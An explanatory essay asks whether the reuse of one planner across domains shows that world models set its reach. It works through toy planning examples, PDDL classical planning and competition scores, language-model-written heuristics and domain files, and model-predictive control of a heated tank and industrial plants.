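# Does the reuse of one search algorithm across domains show that world models set a planner's reach?

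## What does it mean to separate a planner from its world model?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting where they lead. A chess program plans when it examines the replies to a move before making it, and a delivery robot plans when it compares routes before setting off. Such systems have at least two parts: a world model, which predicts what would follow each possible action, and a search procedure, or planner, which compares the predictions and picks an action. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, mastered Go, chess and Atari video games with nearly the same search procedure and a separately trained model for each game. This could mean that the search is general-purpose and the model determines what a planner can do, depending on what else changes from one game to the next.

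Most of the vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that use rewards to learn which actions to take. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position on a board or the room a robot is in. An action is something the system can do in that state, a transition is the change of state that results, and a reward is a number that scores the transition. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem as a Markov decision process, which has six parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, a distribution over starting states, and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

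A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that gives an action or action probabilities for each state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and a value function estimates that total from any given state. A state can have a high value without giving any immediate reward, such as a corridor that leads a robot to the room where its parcel belongs.

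The term "world model" is less settled. As Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic World Modeling*, a vision researcher may judge a world model by how faithful its generated images look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task. Here a world model is whatever a system uses to predict the results of possible actions, whether people wrote it, fitted it to data or trained a neural network to produce it. Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access to the dynamics, which matters for search because the planner can return to the same state any number of times and try a different action. A robot that has dropped a vase in the real environment cannot go back and test another action.

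Systems differ in when they use the model. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes decision-time planning as a computation that outputs one action for the current state, after which the system usually discards the intermediate results. MuZero plans this way. In background planning, the system uses simulated experience to improve a stored policy or value function for many states in advance, then acts by consulting it. DreamerV3, which learned tasks as different as Atari games and Minecraft, works this way. A model-free method learns its policy or value function from real experience and does not plan with a model.

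The last label describes how people built a system, not necessarily what happens inside the trained network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a definition of decision-time planning that drops the usual requirement of an explicit world model, so a network without one can still count as planning.

### One procedure, two domains

The small planner below is enough to show the separation. It tries every pair of actions, adds up the predicted rewards, and returns the first action of the best pair. The argument `V` is a value function for the state where the lookahead stops, and for now it is zero everywhere.

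```
def plan(s, model, V):
    best = None
    for a1 in model[s]:
        s1, r1 = model[s][a1]
        for a2 in model[s1]:
            s2, r2 = model[s1][a2]
            total = r1 + r2 + V[s2]
            if best is None or total > best[0]:
                best = (total, a1)
    return best[1]
```

The first domain is a building with three rooms in a row. A robot holding a parcel stands in the mailroom. Moving costs 1, except that the move into the office delivers the parcel and earns 10. The second domain is a shop whose shelf holds one unit of stock. If a unit is there in the morning, the shop sells it that day for 5. A new unit costs 3 and arrives overnight. These are the two models in full:

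| Domain | State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | mailroom | stay | mailroom | 0 |
| Delivery | mailroom | east | corridor | −1 |
| Delivery | corridor | west | mailroom | −1 |
| Delivery | corridor | east | office | +10 |
| Delivery | office | stay | office | 0 |
| Stock | empty | wait | empty | 0 |
| Stock | empty | order | one unit | −3 |
| Stock | one unit | wait | empty | +5 |
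| Stock | one unit | order | one unit | +2 |

Starting in the mailroom, and with an empty shelf, the procedure compares four plans in each domain:

| Delivery plan | Total | Stock plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 0 | wait, wait | 0 |
| stay, east | −1 | wait, order | −3 |
| east, west | −2 | order, order | −1 |
| east, east | **9** | order, wait | **2** |

The search procedure sends the robot east in one domain and orders a unit in the other. In both domains the better plan begins with a loss, so a procedure that maximized only the next reward would have kept the robot in the mailroom and the shelf empty. The code contains no reference to rooms or stock. Only the table and the starting state that indexes it changed between the two runs.

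A planner's *reach* is the range of situations and goals for which it finds plans that work in the real environment. A planner can always find the best plan according to its model and still have almost no reach. The model doesn't have to be accurate in every entry, though. If the shop's table gave the sale price as 4 instead of 5, ordering would still score higher than not ordering, by 1 to 0. If the table gave the price as 2, ordering would score −1, and the planner would leave the shelf empty even though a unit really sells for 5.

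A model's usefulness to a planner depends on whether it ranks the options correctly. For a given set of policies, Alver and Precup call a model "performance-resembling" if any policy that does at least as well as another in the model also does at least as well in reality, and "performance-contrasting" if the order reverses. They prove that when a model reverses the order of a lightly planned policy and a fully planned one, the lightly planned policy does at least as well in the real environment, so more search in a misleading model can make the result worse.

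The rules of Go and chess give a planner an exact model, so it can look many moves ahead without accumulating errors. *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (Plaat, Kosters and Preuss, 2020) contrasts this with learned models, whose errors carry over from each predicted step to the next, so planning far ahead works only if the model is good enough.

### From reuse to confinement

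Written out as an argument, the inference from reuse runs as follows.

1. One search procedure finds working plans in domain A when it has a model of A, and in domain B when it has a model of B. (The *reuse claim*.)
2. The search procedure is the same in both, so it cannot explain why a system is competent in one domain and not in the other.
3. Only the model differs.
4. So the model explains why the planner is competent in one domain and not in the other. (The *model claim*.)
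5. So a planner whose model covers only A cannot plan effectively in B. (The *confinement claim*.)

The reuse claim is only that some search algorithm can be used in more than one domain, so two domains with unchanged code are enough to establish it. The robot and shop examples already do this on a small scale.

The model claim depends on the third step, so it needs a controlled comparison. If some other part of the system changed together with the model, that part could be responsible for the result. A correct model also doesn't guarantee competence. If we add a lobby between the corridor and the office and enter it correctly in the table, the robot needs three moves to deliver the parcel. The procedure looks only two moves ahead, so the best total it can find is 0, for staying put. Looking three moves ahead would fix this, and so would a better `V`.

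Confinement is even harder to establish, because it is a claim about everything a system might do outside its model's domain. Even if the model claim is true of the robot, and all of its competence comes from its table, the robot may also try doors missing from the table and record what happens. The table then grows, and the robot is no longer confined. Chu and colleagues reserve the highest of their three levels of world modelling, the Evolver, for systems that revise their own model when its predictions fail. The confinement claim therefore needs evidence that the model stays narrow and that no learned policy extends the system's competence beyond the model's domain.

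The answer matters in practice for AI safety. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses making an AI safer by restricting what it may model, especially human minds. Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* notes that it is hard to leave one part of reality out of a model that predicts the rest well, because most facts are linked to many others.

### What else could explain the competence

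Learned guidance, meaning the policy and value function that steer a search, is the main alternative to the model as an explanation of a planner's reach. Suppose we remove the second step of lookahead from the procedure above and choose the action with the highest R(s, a) + V(s′), where s′ is the predicted next state. If V is 10 for the corridor and 0 for the mailroom, and 5 for a stocked shelf and 0 for an empty one, going east still scores 9 and ordering still scores 2, because the value function now supplies what the second step of the search used to compute.

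This holds beyond the example. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that looking several steps ahead is a special case of looking one step ahead with a suitable value function at the end. He finds AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, very similar in design to the model-predictive control that engineers use on industrial processes, in that both optimise over a limited horizon and then rely on an estimate of what lies beyond it. In the example, a policy table with the entries "mailroom: east" and "empty: order" would even produce the same first actions with no model and no search.

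Alver and Precup describe planning of any kind as a function that takes a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better according to the model. Both inputs can differ between domains, so a planner's competence may already have been present in the policy it was given.

Comparisons across domains are an especially poor way to separate a planner's contribution from its world model's. In the LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth (2022) argues that search is retargetable, meaning that one procedure can accept many different goals, and that the heuristics that make it efficient tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. A rule like "first try the roads that point towards the destination" helps a driver reach almost any destination but is no help in moderating an online debate. If that is right, changing the goal in a familiar environment leaves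 the heuristics mostly intact, but moving to a new environment, as from Go to Atari, replaces both the heuristics and the world model.

johnswentworth also points to general methods for generating heuristics, such as ignoring the walls of a maze and using the straight-line distance to the exit. These methods partly solve the problem, because when a planner derives its guidance from its world model in this way, the guidance and the model are no longer separate possible explanations for the planner's reach.

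The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) makes the objection more broadly. In a fully factored system, one could replace the world model, the planner or the reward function without changing the other two. Many learned systems aren't built like that, because planning from scratch at every step takes too much computation. Training instead stores the results of planning in policies and value functions, which then depend on the reward they were trained for. Even the model may depend on the reward, since a model trained only to serve one reward can discard whatever is irrelevant to it. The third step of the inference, that only the model differs, is then false for the systems that made the inference attractive.

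Training data is a rival of another kind, since it acts through the model and the guidance. Moerland and colleagues give the simplest method for learning a model from experience, which is to count:

T(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / Σ n(s, a, ·)

Here n(s, a, s′) is the number of times action a in state s led to s′, and the sum runs over all outcomes seen. Suppose the robot has tried the office door ten times and it jammed twice, each time leaving the robot in the corridor with a penalty of 1. The model then gives delivery a probability of 0.8, and the plan "east, east" has an expected total of −1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 6.8. If the robot had never tried the door, the formula would give 0/0, and the search would have no delivery to find. The cause would be poor coverage, not a fault in the search or the learning method. Coverage is how well the data samples the situations and actions that the model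 will have to make predictions about.

People also supply the goals and the list of actions, which is easy to overlook because both are stored in the model's table. If someone sets the reward for entering the office to 0, the robot stays where it is. If someone deletes "order" from the shop's actions, the planner can't restock the shelf, however deeply it searches.

Some recent experiments hold enough fixed to separate these explanations. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) compares several learned models under one planner, the cross-entropy method. This planner samples many action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted outcomes and samples again near them. Its settings are the same for every model within each environment, so a difference in success cannot come from the search settings, though it could still come from each model's training data.

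*Search or Scoring?* (2026) diagnoses individual failures by using the planner's own cost to score an action sequence known to reach the goal. If this known solution scores better than the plan the search returned, the search missed it; if it scores worse, the scoring is wrong and more search will not help. In one setting, the cost separated successes from failures well when applied to the image the simulator reached (0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but barely better than chance when applied to the model's prediction of that image (0.54). The fault was therefore in the prediction, not in the measure of the goal. Across four environments and three world models, the type of failure varied with both the setting and the model. In PushT, a task where the planner must push a T-shaped block into place, reducing only the models' numerical precision turned the failures into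 scoring failures.

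## What happened when planners were given their models as written domain files?

Classical planning is the closest real counterpart to the delivery robot and the shop. The planner is a fixed program, and people write a text file describing each new domain. Nobody retrains anything between domains, so if the model alone determines what a planner can do, we should see that here.

The idea goes back to the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw began in 1957. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operator (an action) that reduces differences of that kind. If the situation did not yet allow the operator, the program set a subgoal of making it possible. The same code worked on logic exercises and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. But for each task, people supplied both the operators and a table of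 which differences each operator reduces. The table guided the search, so the model was not the only thing that changed between tasks.

*Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) dates the next step, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver (STRIPS), to 1971. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built it to plan for a mobile robot called Shakey. Later planners kept its format for actions, which lists each action's preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. In 1998 the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) made this format a common standard. The International Planning Competition also began that year, and it scheduled a numeric track for 2026.

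A PDDL task usually comes in two files. The domain file contains the kinds of fact and the actions, and the problem file contains the objects, the starting state and the goal. This action belongs to a domain in which a robot carries parcels between rooms:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?p ?r)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r)
                     (parcel-at ?p ?r)
                     (hand-empty))
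  :effect (and (holding ?p)
               (not (parcel-at ?p ?r))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

The robot can pick up parcel `?p` in room `?r` if both are in that room and its hand is empty. Afterwards it holds the parcel, and two facts have stopped being true. Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*, give the exact rule. A state s is the set of facts that are true. An action a is applicable if all its preconditions are in s, and it leads to the state

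(s \ eff⁻(a)) ∪ eff⁺(a)

where eff⁻(a) are the facts it makes false and eff⁺(a) the facts it makes true. A program that implements this one rule can simulate any domain that someone writes in the basic language. The reuse claim is therefore true of PDDL planners by design. How far their reach extends in each domain is another matter.

### Why a correct file is not enough

A domain with n facts has up to 2ⁿ states, and in some problems even the shortest plan has close to 2ⁿ steps. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in the propositional case, where specific objects replace the variables. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes.

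Planning is in this class because a program can guess a plan one action at a time while storing only the current state and a step counter of n bits. By a classic theorem, systematic search can replace the guessing and still use only polynomial memory. Planning is also as hard as any problem in the class, because any computation that uses polynomial memory can be written as a planning problem. Facts record the contents of each memory cell and the machine's position, each action carries out one step, and the goal is the accepting state. A plan then exists exactly when the computation accepts.

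So unless P equals PSPACE, no planner solves every propositional problem in polynomial time, even when all the files are correct. This is a worst-case result, and individual domains can be much easier. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes ten domains, ranging from Spanner, where the best plan can be found in polynomial time, to Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that is itself PSPACE-complete. LAMA, a strong general planner, scored 37.7 out of 90 on Sokoban and only 30.0 on Spanner. The organisers chose the task sizes, so the two scores don't cleanly measure difficulty, but something other than complexity must be limiting LAMA on Spanner, probably its heuristic.

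### Computing a heuristic from the file

A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal. Delete relaxation computes one from the PDDL description by removing every `not` effect. In the relaxed problem facts only accumulate, so a robot that moves is also still in the room it left, and a hand that picks up a parcel still counts as empty. Finding some relaxed plan is easy because no action can undo another's effects, and the length of that plan is the estimate.

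Suppose the mailroom, corridor and office lie in a row. The robot and two parcels are in the mailroom, and the goal is to have both parcels in the office. Besides picking up, the robot can move to a neighbouring room or put a parcel down, which empties its hand. The shortest real plan has ten actions, since the robot has to make two trips. The shortest relaxed plan has six: pick up both parcels, move to the corridor, move to the office, put both down. After each possible first action the estimates are:

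| First action | Shortest relaxed plan from there | Estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up a parcel | corridor, office, put down, pick up the other parcel, put down | 5 | 9 |
| move to the corridor | mailroom, pick up, pick up, office, put down, put down | 6 | 11 |

In the first row, the robot can pick up the second parcel in the mailroom after going to the office only because the robot still counts as being in the mailroom. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate, so it chooses the state where the robot has picked up a parcel. The estimates are much too low, but they rank the two options correctly. They are less helpful while the robot carries the first parcel to the office, because the estimate stays at 5 for two moves and gives the search no sign of progress.

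The planner Fast Forward, from 2000, popularized an estimate of this kind, called h^FF. Fast Forward uses any relaxed plan it can find quickly, because finding the shortest one is NP-hard.

Delete relaxation uses the same method as johnswentworth's example of the maze without walls. In both, the solver ignores most of the problem's constraints, solves what remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first look for a free hour and only later think about the shop and the frozen food. johnswentworth calls problem relaxation an "existence proof" that general-purpose generators of heuristics are possible.

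Leon Lang replies in a comment that "relax the problem" may not be a clear instruction, since a person seems to need some idea of the problem's structure before knowing how to relax it. PDDL avoids this difficulty because it lists the facts that each action makes false, and delete relaxation ignores that list. A game simulator in ordinary code, or a neural network, contains no such list, so whether the recipe works depends on the form of the model as well as on what it predicts.

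Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, ran experiments that put the argument to the test. They kept one planner, one search algorithm (greedy best-first search) and eight domain files fixed, and changed only the heuristic. One version had no guidance, one used h^FF, and others used heuristics that language models had written in Python, one for each domain. For these, the researchers gave a language model the domain file, two example tasks and some worked examples from other domains, asked for 25 candidates, and kept the one that did best on training tasks. The table gives the number of test tasks solved, out of 90 per domain, with DeepSeek R1 as the language model:

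| Domain | No guidance | h^FF | Written by DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 6 | 24 | 66 |
| Miconic | 30 | 74 | 90 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Sokoban | 24 | 31 | 30 |
| Floortile | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| All eight domains | 120 | 243 | 373 |

h^FF doubled the number of solved tasks even though it contains no knowledge specific to these domains. But it added nothing in Spanner, where an agent walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners, and uses them to tighten nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once, but h^FF's delete relaxation ignores the effect that uses it up. A single spanner therefore appears to be enough for every nut, and the heuristic doesn't guide the search to collect the others before the agent passes them. Six general heuristics in Fast Downward, a much faster planner written in C++, also solved exactly 30 of the 90 tasks. DeepSeek R1's heuristic, which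 reserves a different spanner for each nut, solved 70.

Within each row of the table, the world model and search algorithm are the same, so the whole difference comes from the heuristic. On these eight domains, a better heuristic tripled the planner's coverage (the number of tasks it solves).

I would count DeepSeek R1 as a further, though qualified, success for johnswentworth's argument. The same prompt template produced the heuristics for all eight domains. But unlike delete relaxation, which derives its guidance only from the world model, a language model also brings knowledge from its training that is not in the domain file.

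### The same files in different planners

The planning competition gives every entrant the same files, time and memory. In 2023 its satisficing track, which accepts any plan but gives cheaper plans a higher score, used seven new domains with 20 tasks each. A task is worth between 0 and 1 point. These are the scores of Scorpion Maidu, which shared first place, of LAMA, which the organisers ran as a baseline, and of an entry called hapori-epsdt:

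| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | LAMA | hapori-epsdt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum circuit layout | 19.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Rubik's Cube | 14.2 | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| Recharging Robots | 13.9 | 13.2 | 5.4 |
| Ricochet Robots | 11.4 | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Folding | 6.8 | 9.7 | 7.4 |
| Slitherlink | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Labyrinth | 0.0 | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| Total | 71.9 | 68.8 | 33.6 |

Scorpion Maidu went from almost full marks in one domain to nothing in another, although it had a correct model of both. The models alone cannot explain this, because hapori-epsdt had the same two files and showed the opposite pattern. Fišer and Pommerening (2023), in *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, note that Labyrinth, a board game in which the maze moves, is often hard to ground, meaning that planners struggle to replace the variables in its actions with all the relevant combinations of objects. Many planners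 do this before searching, so one planner's method can fail on a file that suits another's.

Planners have also improved a great deal on the same domain files. Lequen and colleagues ran 29 planners from 1998 to 2023 on 42 domains, all on modern hardware. The three planners from 1998 solved between 37 and 42 tasks each, Fast Forward solved 537, and Levitron, from 2023, solved 953. Some of the oldest programs needed a preprocessor to read the files, but that hardly explains a gap of this size. Even so, no planner came first in more than 17 of the 42 domains, counting ties. System R, from 2000, solved all 30 tasks in a domain called Scanalyzer, where almost no other planner solved more than 20.

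Since different planners fail on different tasks, many entrants submit portfolios, which divide the time among several planners or choose one for each task. In the competition's learning track, the portfolio Fast Downward Stone Soup scored 574.1 out of 900, 11 percent more than LAMA's 517.6. More than half of the difference came from the Spanner domain, where the portfolio scored 60.7 and LAMA 30.0. In a separate track for hierarchical planning, Taitler and colleagues calculated that picking the best planner for each domain would have solved 590 tasks, 45 more than the best single planner.

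Tuning a planner's settings for each domain has a more mixed record. *On the Effective Configuration of Planning Domain Models* (Vallati, Hutter and colleagues, 2015) cites average speed-ups of up to 23 times for one planner and 118 times for Fast Downward. But in the 2023 learning track, a tuned version of Fast Downward scored only 445.7, well below the untuned LAMA. That contest allowed training only on easy tasks but tested on easy, medium and hard ones, so the tuned settings may have suited small problems better than large ones.

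Even the order of the lines in a domain file can affect how many tasks a planner solves. In their 2020 experiments, Vallati and colleagues took 13 domain files and made 50 versions of each by shuffling the order of the predicates, the actions, and the preconditions and effects within each action. Order has no meaning in PDDL, so all 50 versions predict the same results. But the planner Probe solved 104 tasks with the best version of each file and 67 with the worst. Depending on which versions it and the other planners were given, it could have finished anywhere from second to eleventh among twelve. The winner, Cedalion, was barely affected, solving 144 or 145 tasks.

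The researchers suspect that ties cause this sensitivity to ordering. Many states have the same estimate, and a planner often takes whichever comes first. Fast Downward sorts the actions alphabetically before it searches, which may be why planners built on it, including Cedalion, were usually less sensitive. In the 2015 experiments, an automatic search for good orderings raised Probe's success on a Tetris domain from 16.7 to 51.9 percent.

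More substantial rewriting can have an even larger effect. The goals in the original Slitherlink file required certain facts to be false, and very few planners solved any of its tasks. Planners did much better after the organisers' translation tool expressed the same goals without negation. If a world model is whatever predicts the results of actions, a planner's reach can change a great deal while its world model stays the same.

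### When language models write the model

Language models let researchers reverse the comparison by keeping the planner fixed and varying the quality of the written model. Translating only the goal is fairly easy. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six language models goals that video game testers had written in everyday language, and all six translated more than 92 percent correctly.

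Writing the domain as well is harder. In *AlgoPilot* (2026), GLM-5 got 47 to 55 percent of PDDL tasks right and Qwen3-Coder less than 8 percent. All the failures came from files that were missing, malformed or unsolvable, and none from a plan that was valid for the file but wrong for the task. Qwen3-Coder mostly failed because it wrote Python instead of PDDL. No planner can use a file it cannot parse, and *PDDLCoder* (2026) found a similar spread in syntax alone. A Gemma model produced valid PDDL syntax in 92.5 percent of cases, GLM 4.7 Flash in 37.7 percent and Llama 4 Scout in 6.6 percent.

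*UniDomain* (2025), which builds PDDL domains from demonstrations of robot tasks, also reports errors in content. Among the domains that failed, 48 percent had syntax errors, 39 percent lacked a critical action and 35 percent had an action with contradictory preconditions and effects. A repair loop fixed all of these. When the system later planned for new tasks, a third of its failures still came from a domain that lacked a necessary action or predicate. This is a little direct evidence for the confinement claim, although here the problem can be fixed by adding the missing lines to the file.

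Other researchers use language models to write a game's rules as a program. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions such a program needs, including ones that return the legal moves, the state after a move, whose turn it is and the final payoffs. Monte Carlo tree search can then use the program without training. The search builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time, favouring moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried.

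In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on ten games, including four they invented so that the language model could not have seen them. For each game, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules in plain language and records of five playthroughs, and wrote a simulator in Python. Automatic tests compared the simulator with the records and sent any errors back for correction. The planner then ran 1,000 simulations before each move.

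The written model was correct for all five games without hidden information, including backgammon and an invented variant of chess. The planner played about as well as an identical planner with the true game code, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. This comes close to changing only the model, though for one of the five games Gemini also wrote a value function. In the others, the search judged new positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. Random play is another general source of guidance, and unlike delete relaxation it needs only a working simulator.

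The five games with hidden information, such as poker, needed a different version of the search and an extra function to guess the hidden cards. Four of the models predicted at least 98 percent of test transitions correctly. The gin rummy model reached only 79 percent in the paper's text, or 75 percent in its table, even after 500 calls to the language model. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's scoring, which has several stages that are hard to reconstruct from a few recorded games.

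A model can also score high on such tests despite a serious mistake. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small war game with a tiebreak rule that decides 2.5 percent of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. A model without this rule can pass every test on randomly sampled games, and it is right about more than 98 percent of the states that the planner visits. But a planner using a hand-built model that also lacked the rule won 40.4 percent of its games against an opponent with the true rules, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5 percent when both sides had the true rules.

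The expected harm from a rule that the tests fail to catch is

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

where the play cost is the loss in win rate, the rarity is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the test. With a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 0.025, a test of 20 games misses the rule 60 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.055. With 100 games it misses the rule 8 percent of the time, and the expected loss falls to 0.007.

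The language model could not necessarily correct the error once it was caught. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, models from the GPT-5 family accurately wrote down the rules they were given, but they never worked out the missing rule from examples, even from examples chosen to show it. Adding the rule to the written description worked better than adding data.

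## How does model-predictive control reuse one planner across machines?

With model-predictive control (MPC), engineers have reused one planner on refineries, power stations and robots. They usually fit the model to measurements of the machine instead of writing it by hand as in PDDL. Inputs such as valve positions and heater power vary continuously, so the planner can't list every plan and compare them.

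The controller repeats four steps:

1. Measure or estimate the current state.
2. Use the model to find the sequence of inputs with the lowest predicted cost over the next N time steps, within the machine's limits.
3. Apply only the first input.
4. Wait for the next time step and start again.

Discarding the rest of the plan may look wasteful, but the next measurement will include whatever the model failed to predict. In step 2, the controller minimises

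Σ ℓ(xⱼ, uⱼ) + V_f(x_N), summing over j = 0, …, N − 1

subject to xⱼ₊₁ = f(xⱼ, uⱼ), u_min ≤ uⱼ ≤ u_max, and any limits on the states. Here x₀ is the measured state, the later xⱼ are predictions, uⱼ are the inputs and f is the model. The stage cost ℓ counts the cost of each step, and N is the horizon. The terminal cost V_f estimates the cost of everything after the horizon, so it does the job that the value function `V` did for the delivery robot.

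### Heating a tank

Let x be the temperature of the water in a tank, in degrees above the room, and let u be the heater's power in kilowatts. Every ten minutes the temperature changes according to

xⱼ₊₁ = a xⱼ + b uⱼ

In a small tank with a = 0.9 and b = 2, the water keeps 90 percent of its excess heat and each kilowatt adds 2 degrees. The target is 20 degrees above the room. Holding that temperature takes 1 kW, since 0.9 × 20 + 2 × 1 = 20, and the heater can supply up to 6 kW. With a horizon of two steps, a suitable cost is

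(x₀ − 20)² + (u₀ − 1)² + (x₁ − 20)² + (u₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 20)²

where the last term is the terminal cost.

Suppose the water starts at 10 degrees. Working backwards gives u₁ = 1 + 0.36(20 − x₁) as the best second input for any x₁. Substituting this into the cost leaves (u₀ − 1)² + 1.162(x₁ − 20)² plus a constant. Since x₁ = 9 + 2u₀, the minimum is at u₀ = 4.70 kW.

A larger tank holds twice as much water and loses heat at the same rate, so a = 0.95 and b = 1. The same calculation gives:

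| Tank | a | b | First input | Predicted x₁ | Second input | Predicted x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.9 | 2 | 4.70 kW | 18.4 | 1.57 kW | 19.7 |
| Large | 0.95 | 1 | 6.00 kW | 15.5 | 3.14 kW | 17.9 |

Without the heater's limit, the best first input for the large tank would be 6.62 kW. Ten minutes later, the controller's horizon reaches one step further, and the controller applies 3.53 kW instead of the 3.14 kW it had planned.

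Only two coefficients changed between the tanks, so the example supports the reuse claim. It is also a small counterexample to confinement. If an engineer forgets to change the coefficients, the controller heats the large tank with 4.70 kW, and the water reaches 14.2 degrees instead of the predicted 18.4. But the controller measures the shortfall and keeps heating. After half an hour the water is at 18.1 degrees, whereas the correct model would have resulted in 19.3.

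The planner works with an inaccurate model of the domain because the tanks are similar and each measurement corrects the last prediction. But if the small tank's heater were more than about 2.6 times as strong as the model assumes, the temperature would swing around the target without settling.

The terminal cost also depends on the tank. Suppose the planner looks only one step ahead and uses the terminal cost P(x − 20)². It will choose the same input as a planner with an infinite horizon, as long as the heater stays within its limits, if P satisfies

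P = 1 + a²P / (1 + b²P)

This gives 1.167 for the small tank and 1.548 for the large one. As with delete relaxation, the planner's guidance changes between domains, but a general method can compute it from the model.

### Measuring the model

System identification means finding coefficients such as a and b from data. Suppose an engineer runs the small tank's heater at 3 kW, starting from room temperature, and the tank is 6 degrees above room temperature after one step and 11.4 degrees above after two. The first reading gives b = 6/3 = 2, and the second gives a = (11.4 − 6)/6 = 0.9. Because real readings are noisy, engineers collect many and choose the coefficients that minimise the sum of (xₖ₊₁ − a xₖ − b uₖ)².

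The input has to vary during the test. If the heater stays at 1 kW and the water at 20 degrees, every reading gives the same equation, 20a + b = 20. The correct coefficients satisfy this equation, but so do a = 1 and b = 0, which describe a tank whose heater has no effect. More readings under the same conditions would not show which pair is correct.

In industry, this step can take longer than any other. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, describe plant tests that can run day and night for 5 to 15 days. Engineers step each input 8 to 15 times, usually one input at a time, and aim for a response at least six times as large as the noise.

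They then validate the model on data they did not use for fitting. Prediction errors build up from step to step, so a good test covers many steps without a fresh measurement. Qin and Badgwell also describe simulations in which engineers alter the model to see whether the controller still works. They describe a later trial in the plant, in which the model makes predictions but does not yet control the plant.

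Models fitted only to data generally can't predict behaviour outside the range of that data. Models derived from physical laws cover a wider range but cost more to develop. One commercial product, Aspen Target, combined a linear model with a neural network and calculated a confidence level for the network in the current situation. When confidence fell, it gradually switched the network off and relied on the linear model. Its reach could therefore extend somewhat beyond the network's training data, if the linear model was still adequate there.

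### From one refinery to thousands of plants

Engineers developed MPC independently in France and the United States. Richalet, Rault and colleagues waited to publish *Model Predictive Heuristic Control* (1978) until their software, IDCOM, had controlled a dozen large industrial processes for more than a year. They describe a distillation column at an oil refinery, a 250-megawatt steam generator and a plant that makes PVC.

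IDCOM stored each model as an impulse response, a list of the effects a brief input has at each later step. For the small tank, the list would begin 2, 1.8, 1.62. The refinery column needed twelve lists of 30 numbers each. A predicted output is a sum of past inputs weighted by these numbers, so the same algorithm could identify a model by finding the weights from the inputs and outputs, and control the machine by finding the inputs from the weights and the desired outputs.

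At the refinery, IDCOM cut the variance of two important temperatures by three quarters. Operators could then run the column closer to its quality limit, for an estimated gain of $150,000 a year. Richalet and colleagues concluded that the method can control most industrial processes for which engineers can obtain a black-box model. This is an early form of the reuse claim, based on results from real plants.

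But the engineers changed more than the model between their plants. The steam generator's temperatures responded more slowly at low load, so they lengthened the time between control steps as the load fell. One set of response shapes then fitted nearly all loads, and the software only had to keep updating their size. The engineers also chose how quickly each output should return to its target.

The American version, Dynamic Matrix Control, began with a PhD proposal that Charles Cutler wrote in 1969. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) reprints the proposal and a 2010 letter in which Cutler recalls the first trial. In 1973, Cutler managed the catalytic cracking department at Shell's New Orleans refinery. During a strike that year, the staff who took over operations had to stay on site for three or four months. Cutler used the time to write the program and needed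 nobody's permission to test it.

The method stores a step response, which is the effect over time of changing an input and holding it at its new value. For the small tank, the step response begins 2, 3.8, 5.42. The patent that Prett, Ramaker and Cutler filed for Shell in 1979 covers the whole procedure, from disturbing the inputs and recording the effects to using those effects for prediction.

By mid-1999, Qin and Badgwell counted 4,542 applications of MPC with linear models, based on figures from five vendors. Of these, 1,985 were in refining, 550 in petrochemicals, 51 in food processing and 13 in aerospace and defence. The vendors did not classify another 1,601. This is strong evidence that the method carries over to many machines, but each installation also needed a number of decisions by engineers:

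| Setting | In the tank example | In the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost weights | 1 for every term | Weights for errors in outputs and inputs, abrupt input changes and broken limits |
| Horizon | 2 steps | Usually long enough to show the final effect of every planned move |
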